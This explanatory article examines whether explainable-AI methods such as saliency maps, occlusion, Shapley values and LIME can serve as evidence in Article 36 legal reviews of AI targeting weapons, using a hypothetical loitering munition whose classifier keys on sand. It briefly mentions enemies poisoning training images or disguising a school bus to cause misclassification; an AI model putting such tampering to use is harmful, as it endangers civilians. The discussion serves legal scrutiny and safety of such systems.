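# Explainable AI methods as evidence in legal reviews of learned weapons

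## What is a legal weapons review, and why is a learned targeting model hard to review?

In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether international law allows the use of a new weapon before bringing it into service. Many newer weapons, and much of the software that helps officers choose targets, contain a machine-learning model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why such a model produced a particular output. It becomes relevant to a legal review when a lawyer has to judge whether a weapon can tell a tank from a tractor, and the only complete record of how it does so is a file of several million numbers.

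### What Article 36 requires

The main legal source for weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state that is party to the treaty studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether using that weapon, means or method "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review, and they also use the name loosely for equivalent checks by states outside the treaty. The reviewer is the lawyer, official or committee that carries out the review, usually with technical advisers.

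The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means that a review can approve some uses of a weapon and prohibit others. If the law forbids every use, the state may not field the weapon. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that if the law forbids only some uses, the reviewer has to identify them and attach conditions. His example is incendiary weapons. There is no general ban on them, but the rule against unnecessary suffering protects people, so a reviewer should clear an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures and empty vehicles. Australia's official guide has standard wording for such results, under which the weapon is generally lawful, subject to listed "employment considerations".

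A reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies, then whether a specific treaty or customary rule bans or restricts the weapon, and, if none does, whether a general rule does. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and sets aside hypothetical misuse.

Some of the most important general rules hardly enter the review of a rifle, because they depend on the circumstances of each attack and commanders apply them on the spot. These rules are distinction (attack only military objectives), proportionality (do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage) and precautions (do what is feasible to spare civilians). A machine that classifies targets takes over part of the work of distinction, and Buchan holds that a reviewer must then look closely at whether the machine makes compliance harder. He imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine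 gun that, in tests, separates combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist that restricts it to the favourable conditions. The checklist covers speed, ground and weather because the testers thought to vary them. If the vehicle's accuracy had depended on soil colour instead, and nobody had varied that, the checklist would have left it out.

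### Who reviews, and how much outsiders can know

The treaty prescribes no review procedure. Some states have standing committees, while others convene one when needed or leave the review to a single official. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the arrangements of nine states, based on their answers to a questionnaire. Buchan thinks reviewers need not be engineers but must understand the technology well enough to follow its training and test results. He therefore doubts that a commander in the field, even with a legal adviser, could review an AI system properly.

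Few states conduct legal weapons reviews. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 parties to the Protocol. Only nine states had confirmed to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) by 2006 that they had a review mechanism, and her research raised the number to at least 20. Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20. The difference may depend on how much weight one gives to governments' own statements, since Jevglevskaja includes seven of her 20 states, among them Russia and Israel, largely because of what they told arms-control meetings.

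The United States never ratified the Protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of Defense Department policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Israel also reviews weapons without accepting a legal duty under Article 36. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, reply that states have a duty anyway under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges them to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees, but holds that this duty covers only humanitarian law and applies just before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies from the first studies of a weapon and covers all the law that binds the state.

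American policy on autonomous weapons is changing. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for these weapons, requires tests of hardware and software and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The White House has since told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports. For weapons that shoot down drones, a departmental memorandum now calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days after the reviewer receives the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a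 corrected version in November of what appears to be the same memorandum. Ten days is a short time for a reviewer who has to learn how a neural network works, though much depends on what counts as "necessary information".

Most reviews are secret, since they describe what a weapon can and cannot do. Goussac and Liivoja think states have legitimate reasons to withhold a review's result and the technical detail behind it, but could safely say more about how they review, at what stage and by what standards. Some states have begun to do so. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 at which government experts described their national practice to one another. Buchan notes that secrecy leads to uneven rigour and to doubt about whether some states review weapons at all. Secrecy also means that outsiders can seldom find out how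 a reviewer weighed a given piece of evidence.

### When advisory software counts as a means of warfare

In this body of law, a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and its review also covers the parts integral to it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for instance, hold that a missile's review must consider the targeting sensor installed in it. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain links the identification of an incoming rocket to the decision to intercept it.

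Decision-support systems are harder to classify because they inform a human's targeting decision but do not apply force themselves. But Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which, under the definition Buchan adopts, include non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. This includes systems that collect and process information for targeting, but not software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Buchan therefore counts three systems that Israel used in Gaza as means of warfare: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups; Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. He does so even though humans made the final decisions, according to the accounts he relies on.

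The United States, however, reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general, so the same software might need a review in the United Kingdom but not in the United States. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an earlier article by Goussac and Liivoja, warns against drawing the boundary too legalistically. It recommends that states look at what a system does and, if international law regulates that function, check that the system can perform it lawfully, whatever the system's category.

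### How engineers train a targeting model

Suppose a state wants to buy a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its camera is connected to a targeting model, meaning a trained model that detects, classifies, ranks or selects possible targets. The model labels every vehicle in view "armoured military vehicle" or "other", and the munition may attack those given the first label. The supplier trained the model largely on images of deserts, but the state has forests, farmland and towns to defend.

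Something similar may already be in use. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders and other specialists who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to select the target by visual recognition, after operators had steered the drone to the area. The software had apparently picked out the propane tanks. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays these findings from a New York Times investigation.

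To build the vehicle classifier, engineers gather many thousands of images, and people label each one. A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. The model is a neural network, which does simple arithmetic on these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes on the results. A classifier of ordinary size has millions of weights, which usually start out random.

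The chain ends with two totals, one for each label. A standard formula converts them into *confidence scores* that add up to 1. If the total for "armoured military vehicle" is 3.2 and the total for "other" is 0.6, the confidence in "armoured military vehicle" is 1/(1 + e^−(3.2 − 0.6)), or about 0.93.

During training, a program compares the model's scores with the human label and computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If the model gives "armoured vehicle" 0.93 and "lorry" 0.07, the penalty is about 0.07 when the vehicle is armoured and about 2.7 when it is a lorry. The program then works out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the images, the penalties become small. The engineers then stop adjusting the weights and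 test the model on images they had held back from training.

The penalty depends only on the labels, not on whether the model uses tracks, turrets or guns to predict them, so the model can learn any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label. If most of the armoured vehicles in the training images stood on sand and most of the lorries on asphalt, weights that detect sand could lower the penalty just as weights that detect turrets can. Sand would then be a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not reliably in the field.

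An engineer who wants to know which of the two happened can open the file, read every weight and repeat the calculation exactly. But the weights have no names, a single weight may affect the result for both tanks and lorries, and whatever corresponds to "turret", if anything does, may be spread over many of them, so reading the weights doesn't show why the model gave its answer. The confidence score doesn't show this either, since a score of 0.93 can come from a turret or from sand. It can be taken to mean that 93 in every 100 such vehicles are armoured only if someone has checked the scores against labelled images of the same sort. A network can also give a high score to an image quite unlike anything in its training set.

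### Four difficulties for the reviewer

Buchan gives four reasons why even a reviewer with good technical advice may struggle, starting with opacity. Test results may show that a weapon has a very good record of separating combatants from civilians, but without a sound technical explanation of the record, he writes, "such compliance may be more luck than judgement". Luck is a slightly odd word, because a model that labels thousands of unfamiliar images correctly has not done so by chance. The match between the test and the field may be lucky, though, as when the model relies on sand and the test images have sand in them. The reviewer of an artillery shell can use the laws of ballistics to apply results from the firing range to other places. No such theory exists for a vehicle classifier, so test results alone can't establish how it will perform elsewhere.

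The second difficulty is that training data may be incomplete, limited, biased or synthetic (made by computer instead of recorded), so the system may behave unpredictably in surroundings the data did not cover. A reviewer who learns from the documentation that nearly all the images show deserts can restrict the munition's use to deserts without knowing anything about the model's weights. But this works only for gaps that somebody recorded, and a data description that lists terrain may omit the season, the sun's height or the camera angle.

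Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so they gradually become different from the system the reviewer examined. The munition's weights stay fixed in flight, but its supplier will still retrain the model from time to time, and Goussac and Liivoja point out that companies increasingly deliver military AI as a service that they keep updating. Buchan's test for whether an updated system needs another review is whether the change is material. For example, software that defended a state's own networks needs a new review once it can pursue an enemy onto the enemy's networks, but a drone that has only become lighter does not. Belgium likewise reviews weapons already in its arsenal if a modification alters their function, as a Belgian officer told the ICRC. Australia goes further and intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan thinks the law does not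 require. His test is hard to apply to a retrained network, because every weight may have changed while its function on paper stays the same. The test also assumes that someone is monitoring the system for changes. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some of those projects were at an early stage.

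Finally, an enemy can interfere with the system. Hackers may reprogram it during development or in service. They may also change the appearance of objects it observes. Buchan's example is a school bus altered so that the system classifies it as a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja add that an enemy can tamper with the training images, which can make a model misclassify targets in ways that testing under normal conditions would not reveal.

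Buchan concludes that technical experts bear the burden of satisfying the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may restrict the weapon to defensive use or to stable, predictable environments, or require constant direct human control. If no such restriction is possible or sufficient, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

### What the reviewer of the vehicle classifier has to work with

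The reviewer of the hypothetical munition receives a test report giving the share of held-back images that the model labelled correctly, with armoured vehicles it missed reported separately from civilian vehicles it mistook for armour. A description of the training data gives the number of images and the terrain they show. The supplier's documents cover the training procedure, the intended use and the limits the supplier knows of. The buyer cannot simply adopt the view of the supplier or another government that the weapon is lawful; Buchan is firm that each acquiring state must make its own determination. Yet the supplier holds most of the information, and Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers as reasons a state may not get all it needs.

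This file has no results from forest, snow or town, and none for tractors, excavators or other civilian machines that run on tracks. The reviewer has not seen the training images and cannot tell whether anybody tampered with them. No document states what in a picture leads the model to apply the label "armoured military vehicle". The buyer can order more trials, over forest and with borrowed tractors. To find out why the model applies that label, the buyer could ask the supplier to run an explanation method on it, but the reviewer would then need a way to tell whether the explanation was true.

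## What would an explanation have to show to count as evidence?

An explanation counts as evidence only if it makes a legal finding more or less likely to be true. The supplier of the vehicle classifier could produce an explanation in an afternoon, using ready-made software that takes a picture of a tank and colours the pixels it rates as most important to the model's label. Most people would feel reassured if the colour fell on the turret, but to judge whether the picture is evidence, we first need to identify the legal findings and the facts about the model that would support them.

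### From legal findings to facts about the model

Humanitarian law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, count a weapon as indiscriminate if it cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or if they cannot control its effects. They mention the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Engineers can measure a rocket's scatter on a firing range. The loitering munition flies accurately to whatever vehicle its model picks, but it is uncertain which vehicle the model will pick.

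To find that a commander can direct the munition at a military objective, the reviewer has to know how often the model labels vehicles correctly and what the label depends on. The test report gives the success rate for deserts, but the reviewer needs the second fact to judge whether that rate will hold elsewhere. The reviewer has some reason to expect similar accuracy in a forest if the label depends on turrets and gun barrels, which tanks also have there, but not if it depends on sand.

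The law sets no numerical threshold for reliability. Kwik and van Engers point out that it does not demand perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had, and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. They urge states to consider what quantitative standard of reliability would be acceptable. They also rely on a view that sounds stricter, under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. On that view, it matters what the system's label depends on even when the error rate is low, because the error rate only measures performance in conditions that have already been tested.

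The reviewer must also find that users can limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), would prohibit the use of such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Engineers know the blast radius of the munition's warhead, but they know less about what the model does with images unlike those in its training set and whether its errors tend to occur together. Suppose each of twenty munitions has a 2 in 100 chance of picking a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent, the twenty will usually hit one civilian vehicle or none. If the errors share a cause, such as sand, all twenty could pick civilian vehicles on the same day at the same beach car park, even with an average error rate of 2 in 100.

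A state can do much about this without knowing how the model identifies targets. The draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A munition released for ten minutes over an isolated tank depot can do only limited harm, however it recognises tanks. Explanations therefore matter less to this finding than to the question of whether a commander can direct the weapon.

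Finally, the reviewer has to set the conditions of use, which requires knowing which changes in the surroundings make the model perform worse and roughly at what point. An explanation can help by suggesting what to vary. If it indicates that the model relies on sand, the testers can photograph the same tanks on grass and asphalt and run the model on those photographs. The condition in the approval then rests on the test results and hardly at all on the explanation. The reviewer has to rely more on the explanation when nobody can run the trial, for instance because winter is six months away or only the enemy has the vehicles.

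### Five tests for an explanation

An explanation must pass five tests to support any of these findings. It must be faithful to the model, hold beyond the cases it explains, be stable, make sense to a lawyer, and be open to checking by someone other than the supplier. An explanation that passes all five may still lead the reviewer to refuse approval.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's output. It differs from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a model labels a picture of a tank on sand "armoured military vehicle" with a confidence of 0.93, from a gap of 2.6 between its two totals. The supplier's overlay colours the turret. A technical adviser paints the turret out, and the gap shrinks to 2.3, which still gives a confidence of 0.91. The adviser then restores the turret and replaces the sand with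 grass. The gap falls to −0.4, the confidence drops to 0.40, and the label changes to "other". The overlay was plausible because a soldier would look for a turret, but the sand affected the output far more than the turret did. One such trial doesn't settle the matter, since a tank without a turret is a strange picture and a model may react to the strangeness, but it does show that the overlay alone didn't prove what caused the label.

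*Coverage* is how far an explanation reaches beyond the cases explained. A local explanation accounts for a single output, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole class of inputs. Reviewers approve weapons for classes of use, so they need something closer to a global explanation, but suppliers can most easily provide local ones. If a supplier picks fifty overlays that highlight the turret, the reviewer can conclude only that fifty such overlays exist. It would be better for the buyer to select the images at random. If n randomly drawn images contain no exception, then with 95% confidence the share of exceptions in the whole collection is below roughly 3/n, or about 6% for fifty images and 1% for three hundred. This bound applies only to the collection sampled, so a result from three hundred desert images can't be extended to forests. An unfavourable result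 needs far fewer cases, since a single faithful explanation showing that the model relied on sand is reason enough to order more trials.

*Stability* means that an explanation doesn't change when nothing relevant has changed. When the adviser brightens the tank picture slightly, the model's totals barely move, but the colour shifts from the turret to the shadow under the hull. A reviewer who had seen only the first overlay would have written "turret" in the file. Some explanation methods rely on random samples, so even two runs on the same picture can disagree. Instability can also come from the model itself, which may use different cues in two pictures that look alike. A faithful explanation should then change, and the reviewer has learned something worrying about the model. An explanation also describes only one set of weights, so when the supplier delivers an updated classifier, even one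 with the same accuracy, the old overlays describe a model that is no longer in the munition.

An explanation can be true, general and stable and still be useless to a lawyer. The statement that unit 211 in the ninth layer had a value of 4.7 may be correct, but no legal rule refers to such units. *Intelligibility* to a lawyer requires a link between the explanation and a legal category, here that of a military objective. Overlays are harder to interpret than they look. Colour on the lower hull marks a place in the picture, but the cue there might be the tracks, the camouflage paint or the mud. The difference matters because excavators also have tracks and mud. An adviser can translate for the lawyer, but may overstate "the lower hull mattered in these pictures" as "the model recognises tank tracks".

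*Checkability* means that someone other than the supplier can repeat the explanation and try to refute it. If a supplier sends a document full of overlays without giving access to the model, the buyer can't know whether the supplier tried four methods and printed the one that looked best. Buchan quotes a warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality", and an explanation is also just an assertion until the buyer can test it. To run the trial with the painted-out turret, the buyer's advisers only need to submit their own pictures to the exact version of the model that will fly and read the scores. To repeat the supplier's overlays, they also need the explanation software and its settings, and some methods require the model's weights. Suppliers may resist that for commercial reasons.

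Failing some of these tests is more serious than failing others. If an explanation has narrow coverage, the reviewer can approve the weapon for a similarly narrow range of uses, and if it is hard to understand, an adviser can often help. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it may lead the reviewer to skip trials that would have exposed a flaw in the weapon.

### The legal case for explanations

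Salmanowitz (2018) made an early version of the case as a law student, in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was then about to assess the first phase of its explainable AI program. She notes that many experts hold that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as such, because some uses of them might be lawful. Much of the argument is therefore about particular uses, where critics mainly doubt that the weapons can distinguish civilians from combatants in complex surroundings.

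She claims that an explanation shows the limits of this ability, not that it improves it. Operators who test a weapon in simulation could see which objects it recognised, which cues it prioritised and how it dealt with unfamiliar objects. The dispute over distinction could then move from whether anyone can predict the weapon's reactions to whether its decisions are accurate enough. This would be a gain for the vehicle classifier, because operators would discover its reliance on the sand before anyone bought the munition. But it works only if the cues the operators see are the ones that produced the label, and if the simulation contains the things that will matter in the field.

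On proportionality and precautions, Salmanowitz suggests that explanations would let commanders check whether a weapon had taken account of the factors its programmers specified. A weapon might even be allowed to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. She imagines a system reporting that it held back because there were too many civilians in the area. That explanation could be accurate only if the system detected civilians, and the vehicle classifier has two labels, neither of which is "civilian". A rule that makes an attack depend on the explanation also requires the explanation to be reliable. Suppose the munition may dive only when most of the coloured pixels lie on the vehicle. A classifier that relied on sand would usually pass if the overlay method tended to colour vehicles regardless of what the model used.

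She bases accountability on the decision to delegate. If officials have tested the weapon, read its explanations and then decided which tasks to hand over, investigators can trace a later failure to those officials. This seems right when the explanations were sound. She does not discuss who should answer for a failure if the explanation was wrong, and an official who relied on a convincing but false account from the supplier might have a decent excuse. She acknowledges that the whole discussion "hinges on the success" of DARPA's program and similar work.

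Kwik and van Engers base their argument on the wording of the proportionality rule, which refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" and to the advantage "anticipated". The law does not punish people who acted rationally and in good faith but were unlucky, though it does require them to take available information into account. Someone has to be able to foresee, at least roughly, what a weapon will do. This is harder if nobody can follow how a model gets from its input to its output, and Kwik and van Engers trace the consequences before, during and after use.

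Before a weapon is adopted, an explanation helps developers find faults. It has been compared to an exam in which students must show their working, so that the examiner can tell whether a right answer came from understanding. Developers can then tell users about the weaknesses they find, and reviewers can turn them into conditions. When a Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a main factor was that its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know of them. This supports looking for weaknesses early and telling users about them. It less clearly supports using explanations to find them, since harder trials might have found the same weaknesses.

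Kwik and van Engers expect little from explanations during an operation. A commander without an expert present cannot audit an algorithm, and a full analysis is unrealistic when lives are at stake. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that situation, and Kwik and van Engers cite a view that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough. This is a significant concession, since well-designed trials can supply that knowledge without anyone looking inside the model.

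After an attack goes wrong, states have to find out why, prevent a repetition and hold people responsible. Investigators may have little to work with, especially if the weapon destroyed itself on impact. A suspect can also say that nobody could have foreseen the result. Kwik and van Engers illustrate this with the American prosecution of Coscia, a trader whose software placed fake orders to manipulate a market. The court found intent largely because of testimony that he had asked for software with that function. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had discovered fake orders by itself, a conviction would have been doubtful. A commander who had been warned that the munition's classifier mistakes excavators for armour could not say that the loss of an excavator was unforeseeable, whether the warning came from an explanation or from a test with borrowed excavators.

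Their conclusion covers only "fully opaque" systems. They write that no rule expressly forbids opaque AI, but that many legal duties become difficult or impossible to fulfil if a weapon stays fully opaque, so one could argue that a state cannot use such a weapon lawfully. They also say that opacity comes in degrees, which makes it hard to know how the conclusion applies to a classifier with a good test record and some partial explanations.

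The more basic question is whether foreseeing what a weapon will do requires knowing the model's reasons. Kwik and van Engers argue that it does, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. That is a fair objection to relying on tests, but it also applies to explanations that cover only the tested scenarios. Their argument therefore holds only if explanations have wide coverage, and those are the hardest kind to get. They also ask that explanations be both "persuasive" and "accurate". Persuasiveness has some use for commanders who might otherwise ignore a good system, but a reviewer needs accuracy, and a persuasive but inaccurate explanation does harm.

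Buchan puts the burden of explanation on the technical experts. If they fall short, the reviewer can still approve the weapon for restricted use, so an explanation mostly affects how broad the approval can be. The munition might be approved for a strip of desert border on its test record alone, but approval for forests would require either forest trials or a good reason to think that the desert results carry over. Buchan doesn't specify how good the experts' explanation has to be, so an expert could satisfy a reviewer with one that is merely plausible. The five tests are one way to set that standard.

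### What official texts ask for

No treaty in force requires a state to explain how a targeting model reaches its outputs. Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be prohibited by international law, but it does not prescribe a method. Buchan adds that the review is strictly legal, so reviewers need not assess a weapon's efficiency or whether it follows principles on the responsible use of military AI. Explainability appears mostly in those principles. If he is right, a weapon could breach an explainability principle and still pass its legal review, though the lack of an explanation might weaken the evidence that it is lawful.

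NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles of responsible use. Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. This is a political commitment rather than a treaty obligation, and an ally could largely meet it by keeping good records of data, design and testing. In the United Kingdom, JSP 936, an internal Ministry of Defence directive of 2024 on dependable AI, keeps an earlier British principle that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. How much understanding is appropriate for a reviewer, as opposed to an operator or an engineer, remains a matter of judgement.

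US Directive 3000.09 binds the Defense Department, but its requirement for a readily understandable interface concerns displays. A screen can clearly show where the munition is, which vehicle it has selected and how to call it off without indicating why it selected that vehicle. The pending update may change the directive's wording. Australia's 2024 review guide requires officials to repeat reviews throughout a weapon's service life, but does not require them to explain the model.

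The ICRC went further in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, recommending a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The recommendation is not binding on states, and it concerns the weapon's effects, which someone might explain without knowing anything about the model's weights. For example, they might say that a munition struck a tractor because it strikes any large tracked vehicle.

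A duty to explain came closest to entering an international text in the talks under the CCW, but it was then dropped. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contained no such duty. It recommended that states make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects through testing, including realistic simulation, and training for commanders and operators. It also recommended legal reviews, measures against bias in data sets and "understandable human-machine interfaces". A state could follow all of these recommendations without running an explanation method.

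According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft had changed by July 2026, and paragraph 39(c) now required the operation and functioning of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph, arguing that, together with the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, it put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

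On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He kept the paragraph because many others attached great importance to it, but he added clarifications. He also softened the wording slightly, asking states to ensure only that something "can be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

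The compromise lasted about two days. The final text, which the group adopted early on 5 September, contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also omits the references to design and development, the stage at which Kwik and van Engers think states should deal with opacity. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording, but does not say who objected to explainability. The text is not binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

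How much the deletion matters depends on whether the ICRC or the objectors were right about paragraph 39(c). If the ICRC was right, the paragraph only spelled out what the ban on indiscriminate weapons already implies, and states still owe whatever explanation they need to show that they can anticipate a weapon's effects. If the objectors were right, explainability would have been a new duty, which the deletion removed. The ICRC's argument is more convincing for predictability and reliability than for explainability. An unpredictable weapon is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires states to anticipate its effects, but a state could conceivably predict a weapon's effects without having an explanation of its model.

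At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports, and any one of them can block a text because the CCW decides by consensus.

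Reviewers may still want to follow these talks. Buchan holds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change. He notes that some states already consider likely changes in the law, as a matter of policy, to avoid paying for weapons they may soon have to give up. A munition that enters service in 2027 could still be in use if a duty to explain ever takes effect. The buyer would then need access to the model, which is easier to secure in the purchase contract than to request afterwards.

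## How do saliency maps and feature attributions work, and what have they shown about target recognisers?

The supplier's coloured overlay is a *saliency map*, while a *feature attribution* uses numbers to divide credit for the output among the picture's parts. The methods that produce them are all post-hoc, meaning that engineers apply them to a finished model, and nearly all are local, meaning that they explain one output at a time. Many use *gradients*, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. Advisers need the model's weights to calculate gradients, so the access a buyer secures in its contract limits which methods its advisers can run.

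### Covering parts of the picture

Suppose the vehicle classifier labels a picture of a tank in the desert "armoured military vehicle" with a confidence of 0.9. An adviser marks out the gun barrel (G), the tracks (K) and the desert background (D). She makes eight versions of the picture, with each part either intact or covered in plain grey, and leaves the rest of the tank visible. The confidence is 0 with all three parts covered, 0.2 with only the barrel uncovered, 0.1 with only the tracks and 0.4 with only the desert. It is 0.4 with the barrel and tracks uncovered, 0.7 with the barrel and desert, and 0.5 with the tracks and desert.

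*Occlusion* measures how far the recogniser's confidence falls when part of the picture is covered. Covering the barrel lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, so the barrel gets 0.4. The tracks get 0.2 and the desert 0.5. In practice, software slides a grey square across the picture and records the fall at each position.

These numbers add up to 1.1, more than the score itself, because some parts reinforce each other. The barrel adds 0.2 on its own but 0.4 when the tracks and desert are already visible, and occlusion counts that extra 0.2 more than once. Occlusion can also understate a cue's contribution. If either of two cues is enough for the label, covering one of them changes nothing, so both get zero.

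*Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings, avoid this. The adviser starts with all three parts covered, uncovers them one by one and notes how much each adds. She repeats this for every possible order and averages each part's contributions.

| Order of uncovering | G adds | K adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, K, D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| G, D, K | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
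| K, G, D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| K, D, G | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D, G, K | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D, K, G | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The averages add up to exactly 0.9, and the background earns half of it. For n parts, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every group of parts that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are showing. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

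Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a widely used method called SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. But the exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because three parts need eight pictures and fifty would need about a million billion. Software therefore has to estimate the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general-purpose version of SHAP does this by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption holds for photographs of tanks, where barrels and tracks appear together.

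*LIME* fits a straight-line formula that approximates the model's scores near one picture. It makes many altered versions of the picture, collects the model's score for each and fits the formula to those scores, usually giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. Fitted to the adviser's eight pictures with equal weights, the formula is −0.05 + 0.30g + 0.15k + 0.45d, where each letter is 1 if the part is showing and 0 if it is covered. The credits (0.30, 0.15 and 0.45) happen to match the Shapley values, although the formula predicts 0.85 for the intact picture instead of 0.9. If the adviser gives the least altered pictures much more weight, the credits move towards 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. She chooses the weights, and a reviewer who sees only the result can't tell which ones she used.

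These methods all replace part of the image instead of truly removing it, and the answer depends on the replacement. The model might respond to plain grey as it would to asphalt or fog. If the adviser filled the background with grass, she would be asking why the model gave this score for a tank on sand rather than on grass. That is probably the better question for a reviewer thinking about forests and farmland.

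### Following the gradient

Gradient methods are easier to follow if the adviser can fade each part gradually from grey (0) to full strength (1). Suppose the confidence then follows the formula

s = 0.2g + 0.1k + 0.4d + 0.1gk + 0.1gd,

which reproduces all eight scores. The last two terms are the bonuses for showing the barrel together with the tracks or the desert.

*Gradient saliency* measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. In the intact picture, the rate is 0.4 for the barrel (0.2 + 0.1k + 0.1d), 0.2 for the tracks and 0.5 for the desert. These rates equal the occlusion results only because the score in this toy formula changes at a steady rate as any one part fades, which is not true of a real network. On a real picture, the software calculates the rate for every pixel and colours the pixels with the highest rates.

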